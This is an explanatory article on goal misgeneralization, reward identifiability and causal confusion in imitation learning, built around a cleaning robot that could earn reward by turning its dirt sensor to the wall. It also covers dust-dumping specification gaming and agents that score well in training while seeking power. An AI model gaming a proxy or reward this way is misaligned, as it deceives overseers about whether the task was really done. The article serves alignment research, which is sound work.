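# Identifying the intended goal when a proxy earns the same reward in training

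## How training can leave the goal undecided

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend when it meets situations unlike those in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the feedback is correct in every training situation, because the same feedback can fit several goals. Something other than the feedback then determines which goal the system learns. The problem of identifying the intended goal is to find out what that is and to ensure that the system learns the right goal.

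Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system, the *agent*, tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that grades the result. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Training runs in episodes, each a fresh attempt at the task. The *training distribution* is the set of situations that occur in these episodes and how often each occurs. Deployment, when people put the agent to use, has its own distribution, which can differ considerably from the training distribution.

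The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) adds that pursuing the proxy requires radically different behaviour in some new situations, which makes proxies dangerous. "Pursuing" a goal here describes behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, an agent pursues a goal in a given setting if it acts in a way that does well at that goal, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it.

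Intended goals are often about facts that somebody cannot see. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable *observable* for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise. Whether a variable is observable or latent therefore depends on the agent and the time. For example, Neptune was latent for the astronomers who had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

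### The clean room

The designers of a cleaning robot want the room to be clean at the end of each episode (Y). The robot receives the picture from a low camera and a reading (M) of "clean" or "dirty" from a dirt sensor on the wall, but Y is latent for the robot, meaning that it cannot observe Y directly. During training, an inspector checks the floor after every episode and enters a reward of 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is not, so the designers can observe Y. In a customer's home there is no inspector, so Y is latent for the designers too.

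A robot can pursue a goal about a latent fact. It can estimate the state of the floor from the camera and from where it has already vacuumed, much as the weather-reporting system that Friedl and colleagues use as their example can guess at sunshine from temperature and rainfall. The trouble is that it could equally well pursue the reading. After 10,000 episodes the record might look like this:

| Room (Y) | Sensor (M) | Reward if the goal is a clean room | Reward if the goal is a "clean" reading | Training episodes |
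|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | "clean" | 1 | 1 | 7,200 |
| dirty | "dirty" | 0 | 0 | 2,800 |
| dirty | "clean" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| clean | "dirty" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the training rooms the sensor sits behind a grille, and the robot can only get a "clean" reading by cleaning the floor. In some customer's room the sensor will hang loose, and the robot could get the same reading by turning it to face the wall. That room is a *distinguishing situation*, meaning that pursuing the proxy there scores badly on the intended goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formal definition, a situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing to degree C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the intended goal.

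### Why the odds do not move

An observer who wants to know which rule produced the rewards can weigh two hypotheses. One holds that the reward is 1 exactly when the floor is clean, the other that it is 1 exactly when the sensor reads "clean". Bayes' rule, in the form that the tutorial *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* explains, gives the update:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

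The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the floor hypothesis divided by their probability under the sensor hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict all 10,000 rewards with certainty, so the ratio is 1 for each episode and for all the episodes together. An observer who began with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the sensor hypothesis therefore still has those odds after seeing all the rewards.

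Noise in the inspector's entries does not help distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the inspector enters the wrong number 1% of the time. Each entry then has a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, but the probability is the same under both hypotheses, so the ratio is still 1. A single loose sensor would change the ratio. If the floor is dirty, the sensor reads "clean", and the inspector enters 0, that entry has a probability of 0.99 under the floor hypothesis and 0.01 under the sensor hypothesis. The ratio is then 99, and odds of 3 to 1 for the sensor become 33 to 1 for the floor.

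Training a neural network can't pick up anything this arithmetic misses, even though the network is not a Bayesian observer. We could train the robot twice from the same initial weights and with the same random numbers, once with the inspector's entries as the reward and once with the sensor reading. If the two rewards agree in every episode, every update is the same, and both runs produce networks with identical weights. The fact that somebody inspected the floor therefore does not explain what the network does in a customer's room.

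The learning method takes the place of the prior odds. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to random effects, such as the initial weights, and to *inductive bias*, whatever makes a method prefer one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. A prior of 3 to 1 for the sensor would correspond to a network and training procedure that arrive at "get the reading to clean" three times as often as "get the floor clean". The bias need not favour the proxy, but if it does, the data will not correct it.

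More than two goals can fit the record. "Get the inspector to enter a 1" fits it, and so does "vacuum every patch of floor", if that always happened to be enough. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about the motives that training might select in AI systems, sorts these motives into broad families. An AI might aim at reward or at its own continued influence. It might want long-term power and score well in training to get it, or it might have a mix of narrower aims that fitted the training tasks. All of these produce the same behaviour in training if each is pursued optimally, but they lead to different behaviour in deployment.

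### What more of the same data does

Another 90,000 episodes behind the grille would leave the odds exactly where they were. They would buy a better estimate of something else: how rare disagreement between floor and sensor is in training. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for an event that fails to turn up in n independent trials. With confidence 1 − α, its true rate is at most

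1 − α^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the upper bound is just under 0.0003, or three episodes in 10,000. For 100,000 episodes it is about 0.00003. Carter and Woolson, writing about small trials of new medical treatments, warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a few patients were unharmed.

The robot's designers need the same warning. A rate of 0.0003 still permits 300 disagreements in a million rooms just like the training rooms. The record also counts only the disagreements that happened, and the robot's own conduct has a hand in that: a loose sensor leaves no trace if the robot never touches it. (For this reason the formula strictly applies to episodes run with one fixed policy. A robot that is still learning keeps changing what it samples.)

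The larger limitation is that the bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the episodes. If sensors hang loose in four out of ten customers' rooms, the robot may face a disagreement in 40% of its work, even if the training rate is below 0.0003. The designers could not have calculated this from the 10,000 episodes, because none of them came from a customer's room. They have to look at customers' rooms or build training rooms that resemble them.

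### Exact coincidence, near coincidence, and a reward that follows the sensor

So far the inspector has been reliable and the two goals have agreed without exception. Relaxing either condition changes what data can do.

In an *exact coincidence*, situations that would distinguish the intended goal from the proxy have probability zero in training, as when every sensor is always behind a grille. The likelihood ratio between the two goals therefore stays at 1 however long training goes on. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. They prove that, in such an environment, a training method that may return any agent capable on those distributions may return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

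A *near coincidence* leaves a few distinguishing situations in the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the worrying version as one where the share of distinguishing situations is close to 0 in training and close to 1 in deployment. An ideal observer would need very few loose sensors to identify the intended goal, since each such episode gives 99-to-1 evidence. A learner that maximizes average reward can still miss it, because such rare episodes barely affect the average. Suppose one training room in 10,000 has a loose sensor. A robot that pursues the reading leaves that floor dirty and forfeits a reward of 1, which lowers its average by 0.0001. If training stops once the policy is within 0.001 of the best possible average, this robot passes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as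 approximately optimal whenever the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the tolerance. They note that this shows only that misgeneralization is possible. How likely it is depends on inductive bias, which their theorem does not cover.

When the proxy and the intended goal only nearly coincide in training, the obvious remedy is to include more loose sensors and let the inspector grade the results. This requires the inspector to grade those cases correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish the two goals, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those same situations.

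If the designers dismiss the inspector and compute the reward from M itself, the record stays the same as long as the floor and the sensor agree. But a robot that turns the first loose sensor to the wall now gets a reward of 1. The evidence from that episode now favors the sensor 99 to 1, and adding more such rooms would train the robot to turn sensors around. Designers often have little choice because, as Friedl and colleagues stress, a training objective cannot depend directly on a variable that the people who set it cannot observe. Where nobody can inspect the floor, any reward for a clean floor has to depend on a reading or an evaluator's best guess.

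### Wrong rewards and incompetent agents

A more familiar failure, a plainly wrong reward function, can look similar from outside. If the designers rewarded the robot for each gram of dust collected, it could get more reward by emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the dust again. This behaviour would score well in training, where anyone watching could see that the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming, in which the feedback is incorrect, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but underspecified. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) makes the same distinction under the names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

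A reward computed from the sensor is hard to place on either side of that line, because it graded all 10,000 rooms that occurred correctly but would grade some other possible rooms wrongly. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest why the line may matter less than it seems. They expect policies to learn whichever goals correlate most consistently with reward, and either a consistent flaw in the reward or an accident of the environment can create such a correlation.

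An agent can also fail through incompetence. A cleaning robot that spins in a corner when it first meets shag carpet leaves the room dirty, but it isn't pursuing any goal. The best-known agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) ran to the end of a game level and past the coin it was meant to collect. The paper proposes a formal test for misgeneralization, which an agent meets if the intended reward is low and its path is more probable given that it was optimizing some reward than given that it was following an unoptimized rule. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise its failure is one of capability.

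One agent failed in two different ways when conditions changed. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated penalties that it could have avoided by doing nothing.

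Making an agent more competent can make a wrong goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model would ordinarily make the agent fail less, but if the reward model is biased, the agent gets better at reaching the wrong goal. For example, a robot whose reward model favored turning a sensor to the wall would do so faster with a better understanding of sensors.

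## What unlimited data can and cannot determine

In the clean room, 10,000 rewards did not change the odds of the goal being a clean floor rather than a "clean" reading. Designers can also collect other data, such as expert demonstrations or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. A goal is *identifiable* from a source of data if unlimited data from that source would determine it. Most of the exact results about identifiability come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward an expert was pursuing from the expert's policy.

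### Why behaviour underdetermines a reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why an observer cannot recover the expert's exact reward function. First, a reward that is the same in every state makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change which behaviour is optimal. For example, an agent that receives 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states acts the same as one that receives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, the observed behaviour can be optimal under two rewards that differ by more than this kind of rescaling.

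Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, their consequences and the agent's patience. Rescaling a reward, like converting dollars to cents, produces an equivalent one. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from constant rewards and rescaling *representational*, and argue that an algorithm should not have to resolve it. The remaining ambiguity, which they call *experimental*, exists because the expert has acted only in certain environments. Observing the expert in well-chosen others can remove this ambiguity, which includes the choice between the floor and the sensor.

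### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) extends the analysis from expert behaviour to other data. It treats a data source as a function f that turns the true reward R into data f(R). With unlimited data, a sensible learning algorithm ends up with some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R), but the data cannot determine which one. A source *determines the reward up to* a set of transformations if those transformations are exactly the changes to R that leave the data the same.

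Four kinds of change to the reward R(s, a, s′) matter here. This is the reward for a transition in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′.

- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state (zero where an episode ends), and γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. The additions cancel along any path except for a term that depends on where the path began.
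- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same.
- A *mask* changes the rewards of certain transitions arbitrarily, for instance of those that cannot occur.
- An *optimality-preserving transformation* may change anything as long as the same actions remain optimal. Formally, the new reward R₂ must admit a function Ψ on states such that the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before.

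| Unlimited data from | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| an expert who uses every optimal action, in all states | optimality-preserving transformations |
| a Boltzmann-rational expert, in all states | potential shaping and redistribution |
| noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour | masks of impossible transitions |
| noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; masks of unreachable transitions |
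| noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least positive rescaling and masks of impossible transitions; more in some environments |

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much worse they are. The noisy comparisons assume the same pattern of errors in the person who judges. Oddly, this makes a judge who errs more informative than one who never does. Suppose a judge compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which earns nothing, and prefers the transition with probability P. Its reward is then

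R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

where β measures how reliable the judge is. With β = 1, a preference rate of 88% reveals a reward of about 2. A judge who never errs would prefer the transition every time, whether its reward was 2 or 200. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on this exact form of noise, and real people are unlikely to follow it.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the designers want to compute. If they want g(R), say an optimal policy, they can tolerate the ambiguity whenever reward functions that produce the same data, f(R₁) = f(R₂), also give the same result, g(R₁) = g(R₂). In a fixed environment, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues analyse meet this condition for optimal policies. Noiseless comparisons of fragments can fail it because they show which fragment is better but not by how much. Deciding whether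 to take a one-in-ten chance of a better outcome requires knowing how much better it is.

### A three-state example

A three-state version of the clean room can illustrate the difference between harmless and harmful ambiguity. The states are that the floor is dirty, the floor is clean, or the sensor faces the wall. The robot starts with a dirty floor. Vacuuming cleans it with probability 0.8, and if it fails, the robot chooses again. The grille in a training room stops the robot from turning the sensor, but in a room without a grille, trying to turn it always works. The episode ends when the floor is clean or the sensor faces the wall, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

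This example compares three reward functions. The floor reward gives 1 for a clean floor and 0 otherwise. The sensor reward gives 1 for a clean floor and also 1 for a sensor that faces the wall. The shaped reward is the floor reward after potential shaping, with Φ = −0.5 for the dirty state and 0 for the others. It gives 1.5 for a clean floor, 0.5 for turning the sensor and 0.05 for each step that leaves the floor dirty.

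| Reward function | Grille: value of vacuuming | Grille: value of turning | No grille: value of vacuuming | No grille: value of turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0 |
| shaped | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| sensor | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Each entry is the total discounted reward if the robot takes that action first and acts optimally afterwards. For the floor reward, the value V of vacuuming satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.98. Pushing at the grille wastes a step, so its value is 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.88.

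With the grille in place, all three reward functions make vacuuming the best action. The shaped reward never changes the robot's choice, even though it rewards turning the sensor, because it adds 0.5 to the value of every action, with or without a grille. The sensor reward gives exactly the same values as the floor reward in training, but once the grille is gone it favours turning the sensor, which works at the first attempt when vacuuming might not. The sensor and floor rewards differ only on a transition that cannot occur in training, and none of the data sources in the table can determine the reward for such a transition.

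Harmful ambiguity can also arise when every relevant transition occurs in training. For example, suppose a reward function gives 0.75 when vacuuming succeeds and 1 when it fails. Its average in training is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, the same as for the floor reward, so an expert who follows it behaves identically there. On a deep carpet, where vacuuming succeeds half the time, the average falls to 0.5 under the floor reward but rises to 0.875 under this one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for all actions whose consequences change between training and deployment, one can pick any expected rewards in deployment and find a reward function that produces them and differs from the true one only by redistribution in training. Expert policies therefore cannot guarantee that a learned reward will carry over to a new environment. Comparisons of fragments would distinguish the reward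 in this example from the floor reward, since a judge could compare a successful attempt with a failed one. The ambiguity from redistribution also disappears if the designers can assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, though that assumption can be wrong.

Even if the environment stays the same, it may not be enough for a proxy to share an optimal policy with the intended goal, because training rarely finds a perfect policy. Suppose the intended reward gives a robot 10 for vacuuming, 9 for sweeping and 0 for doing nothing, while the proxy gives 10 for vacuuming, 0 for sweeping and 9 for doing nothing. A robot that falls slightly short of the best score on the proxy may do nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has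 a pair of rewards that share their optimal policies but rank other policies differently. A Boltzmann-rational expert's errors reveal the full ranking, but only for the environment in which the expert made them.

### Experts who are not rational

These results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. No simple model captures how people do this. For example, many people seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person for whom buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit has a reward of 30. At first the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth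 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of agents who do not discount exponentially does not provide enough information about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer knows how they discount.

An observer who does not know the expert's failings in advance cannot infer both the failings and the reward from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is the procedure, biases included, that turns R into a policy. The pair explains the person if p(R) equals the policy that the person follows. For any policy and any reward, some planner satisfies this condition, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.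 Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward fits the person's behaviour and makes the assistant's regret at least half the largest possible, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and find three absurd pairs that are close to the shortest possible:

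- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does.

A few extra lines of code turn a description of the policy into any of these explanations. Every explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, so these are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair (p, R) from its mirror image (−p, −R), whose planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. A chess player who captures a queen may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and choose moves that work against that goal. Both accounts predict the same move in every position, so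 watching more games doesn't distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are simple, given a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, because an account of human bias needs a lot of detail and people's judgements of rationality vary a lot. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Yet people agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have got these from observation alone.

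### When the designers know the reward

Designers who train an agent on a reward they chose already know that reward, but they need to know which goal the agent will pursue after training. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution of situations, including those not used in training. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if the policy it assigns to each one is optimal for that distribution.

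Let U be the training objective, Ũ another objective, and S the set of distributions available in training. The dangerous case is when two conditions hold together. The first is *goal-environment ambiguity*, which means that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. The second is *substantial divergence*, which means that every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U on at least one possible distribution.

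The three-state room satisfies both conditions, with the floor reward as U and the sensor reward as Ũ. Vacuuming is the only optimal action behind the grille, and without the grille the only policy optimal for the sensor reward earns 0 on the floor reward, where 0.98 was possible. Substantial divergence is a demanding condition because every policy optimal for Ũ must do badly on U. If vacuuming always succeeded at the first attempt, it would tie with turning the sensor, so some policies optimal for the sensor reward would clean the floor and the condition would fail. That room would still be a distinguishing situation under the definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which requires only some policy optimal for Ũ to do badly on U.

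A training strategy is the combination of an objective, a way of sampling data and a learning algorithm. When both conditions hold, Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues implies that a training strategy that may output any agent robustly capable on S with respect to U may output one that misgeneralizes outside S.

The proof constructs an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. Its policies are therefore optimal for Ũ on the training distributions and, by ambiguity, also optimal for U there. This makes the agent robustly capable in training, so by assumption the strategy may output it. By substantial divergence, there is a distribution on which its policy is very bad for U. In the robot example, this agent vacuums behind a grille and turns the sensor wherever it can.

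The lemma assumes that the strategy is *indifferent* between all agents that are optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know: for all they know, the algorithm may output either of two agents. The lemma would therefore not apply to a strategy that reliably produced the floor-cleaning robot from the same 10,000 episodes, or to one that reliably produced the sensor-turning robot. Real training methods have inductive biases, which the premise sets aside, so they are probably far from indifferent. Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the lemma thus leaves open how likely misgeneralization is. It would hold whether one run in a million went wrong or nearly all of them did. It does show that perfect performance in training does not guarantee that an agent has the right goal. Friedl and colleagues also apply the lemma to systems that answer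 questions.

### Predicting an agent from its record

An observer might try only to predict the agent's next choice, rather than identify its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far a complete record of behaviour allows this. They begin with the generous assumptions that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing and that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the training environment.

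In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximize the share of patients who recover. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. All of these recover under treatment 1, and half recover under treatment 0. Doctors then want to use the system for patients given a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the high value. The training data show how the original 40% respond at that blood pressure, but not how the other 60% would. If the other 60% recover only under treatment 0, treatment 1 helps 40% of all patients and treatment 0 helps 80%. If they recover only under treatment 1, it helps everyone and treatment 0 helps 20%. Judged by the system's own goal, treatment 1 could therefore be worse by 40 percentage points, and treatment 0 could be worse by 80. The observer can't rule out either choice, because the system may hold either of two causal models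 that agree on all the training data but recommend opposite treatments.

Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact. For every choice the observer cannot rule out, some model of the world fits the record and makes that choice best. Their formula implies that, in an example like this one, the observer can exclude either treatment only if more than half of the training patients already had the blood pressure that the drug imposes. A condition that was rare in training, such as a loose sensor, falls far short of that threshold. If the agent learns only that the environment has changed, but not how, the observer cannot exclude any choice, however long the record. Data from several environments and knowledge of the causal structure both narrow the bounds.

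The agent may also have learned a proxy for what the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical AI maximizes its own notion of health instead of recovery. If at least 90% of recovered patients are healthy by that notion, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both become −1, the value they would have with no data.

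## Causal confusion in imitation learning

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the observations recorded at the same moment. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it does not infer a reward. The designers want the policy to respond to what the expert responded to, but training only scores how well it predicts the expert's actions. If something else in the observations predicts those actions nearly as well, the policy may come to depend on that instead. Researchers call this failure *causal confusion*.

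### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks trained to imitate the same human driver. Both get a view of the road through the windscreen. One also gets a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error. On the road, the network without the dashboard view drives well, but the other drives worse despite having more information, because it brakes only when the light is already on.

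A hypothetical example shows how a policy can predict a driver's braking well but still drive badly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver stops ten times for pedestrians, braking for 20 frames each time. In each frame, the brake indicator light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

| Light | Frames in which the driver brakes | Frames in which the driver does not brake |
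|---|---|---|
| on | 190 | 10 |
| off | 10 | 790 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" predicts 980 of the 1,000 actions. It misses only the first frame of each stop and the first frame after each stop. When the same rule controls a car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and stays off unless the car brakes.

The state and action one frame earlier are a common cause, or *confounder*, of the light and the driver's current action. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the light is on now, and the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is probably still braking. De Haan and colleagues call a feature like the light, which correlates with the expert's action without influencing it, a *nuisance variable*. The correlation holds as long as the expert drives, so the usual test on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the problem. The correlation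 breaks when the imitator takes over, because its own actions then control the light.

An intervention distinguishes a cause from a correlate. In causal inference, p(A | X) is the probability of action A among the cases where X happened to take a certain value, while p(A | do(X)) is the probability of A when someone sets X to that value, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the recording, the driver brakes in 95% of the frames with the light on and in about 1% of those with the light off. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would still brake for pedestrians, in 20% of frames, whether the light was on or off. So p(brake | do(light on)) equals p(brake | do(light off)), which means the light does not influence the driver.

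De Haan and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner correctly predicts the expert's actions under every intervention on the observations, it must have the right set of causes. The proof assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are statistically independent only where the causal structure makes them so.

### Tests with the previous action added

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the equivalent of a brake light to five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded its behaviour. They then trained two networks of the same design on these demonstrations. One network received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit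 printed on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the digit.

All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The networks that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the digit on its screen predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

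A real windscreen doesn't display the driver's last action, so de Haan and colleagues also reproduce a more natural case from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to imitate driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the current view and the car's recent positions, and the other received only the view.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
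| distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted better but drove only a little over half as far as the one without. The collision counts are uncertain, with a spread of ±5.72 for the policy with history and ±2.55 for the one without. Wang and colleagues had already reported the drop in performance, but the attribution to causal confusion comes from de Haan and colleagues.

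A standard procedure for finding the nuisance variable from recordings alone, without intervention, tests whether each variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are taken into account. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. The two variables that the expert used shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with its action, and the nuisance variable, the previous action, shared 0.654. Conditioning on the previous step reduced these figures to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which would imply that the expert responded to almost nothing it saw. The procedure fails because the simulator computes each state exactly from the one before, so the current state adds no information and faithfulness does not hold. Many real recordings are also at least partly predictable from the previous step. In driving footage, for instance, the frame of the windscreen looks the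 same in every image.

### Searching for the causes

De Haan and colleagues therefore search for the causes by intervening. If an observation has n features and each of them either influences the expert or does not, there are 2^n possible causal graphs. MountainCar with the previous action added has three features and so eight candidates. With 30 features there are about a billion, far too many to train a policy for each. The method trains one network to play the part of all of them and then looks for the best candidate:

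1. For each training example, draw a random list G of n ones and zeros. Multiply each feature by its entry in the list, which blanks out the features with a zero, and give the network both the result and the list. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever features remain. After training, the list (1, 1, 0) turns it into a MountainCar policy that uses the car's position and velocity and ignores the previous action.
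2. Score candidates by an intervention. If an expert is available, let a mixture of the candidate policies act, find the states in which the candidates disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. A candidate scores well if it predicts the answers. If no expert is available, run a candidate for a whole episode and use the return as its score.
3. Fit a linear regression to the scores, which gives each feature a weight, and draw later candidates mostly from features with high weights. This reduces the problem from 2^n scores to n weights. At the end, keep the features with positive weights.

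In MountainCar and Hopper, scoring by returns took only tens of episodes to bring the confused networks close to the level of networks trained without the previous action. De Haan and colleagues checked that the search had picked the true causes in both tasks. They also compared the method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an imitator until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to reach a similar level on Hopper. It learned equally well with and without the previous action, presumably because its imitator acts in the environment during training, which breaks the false correlation.

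Expert queries worked in the same two tasks, MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, another method, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches. It needed hundreds of queries to get similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for the game score.

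In the Atari games, no single pixel is a cause, so De Haan and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. They trained it to give a *disentangled* description of each screen, one made of 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. Scoring by returns then removed the effect of the printed digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. As a check, they replaced the features that the search had rejected in Pong with random values and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, but the digit changed or became unreadable.

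Disentangled features mattered even in MountainCar. De Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the three numbers of the state, so that each new number mixed the car's position, its velocity and the previous action. The search could then not drop the previous action without also losing some information about the position. It reached a reward of −145 after 30 trial episodes, against −137 with the original numbers, and −165 after 20 expert queries, against −140.

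Both kinds of score bring in information that the demonstrations lack. An episode's return measures the intended goal directly, so the method assumes that the designers can measure it, though only as one total per run. (A reward learned from human judgements can suffer from causal confusion too.)

### Copycats

A policy can often infer the previous action from two successive observations, even without a printed digit showing it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the *copycat problem*. In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. The expert's actions are a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle", so a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. If that policy controlled the car, it would wait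 at the light forever. Wen and colleagues expect the problem wherever the expert's successive actions correlate strongly and the observations reveal the earlier ones.

Designers have good reason to supply several observations, since one frame doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues therefore used six simulated robots and withheld their velocities, so that a policy needed two successive observations to estimate them. To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones were much more predictable than the experts, with a mean squared error on Hopper of about 0.001 for the clone and 0.009 for the expert. On Humanoid, a simulated person, the error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.69 for the expert. Across the six tasks, clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Some clones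 trained on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started to move.

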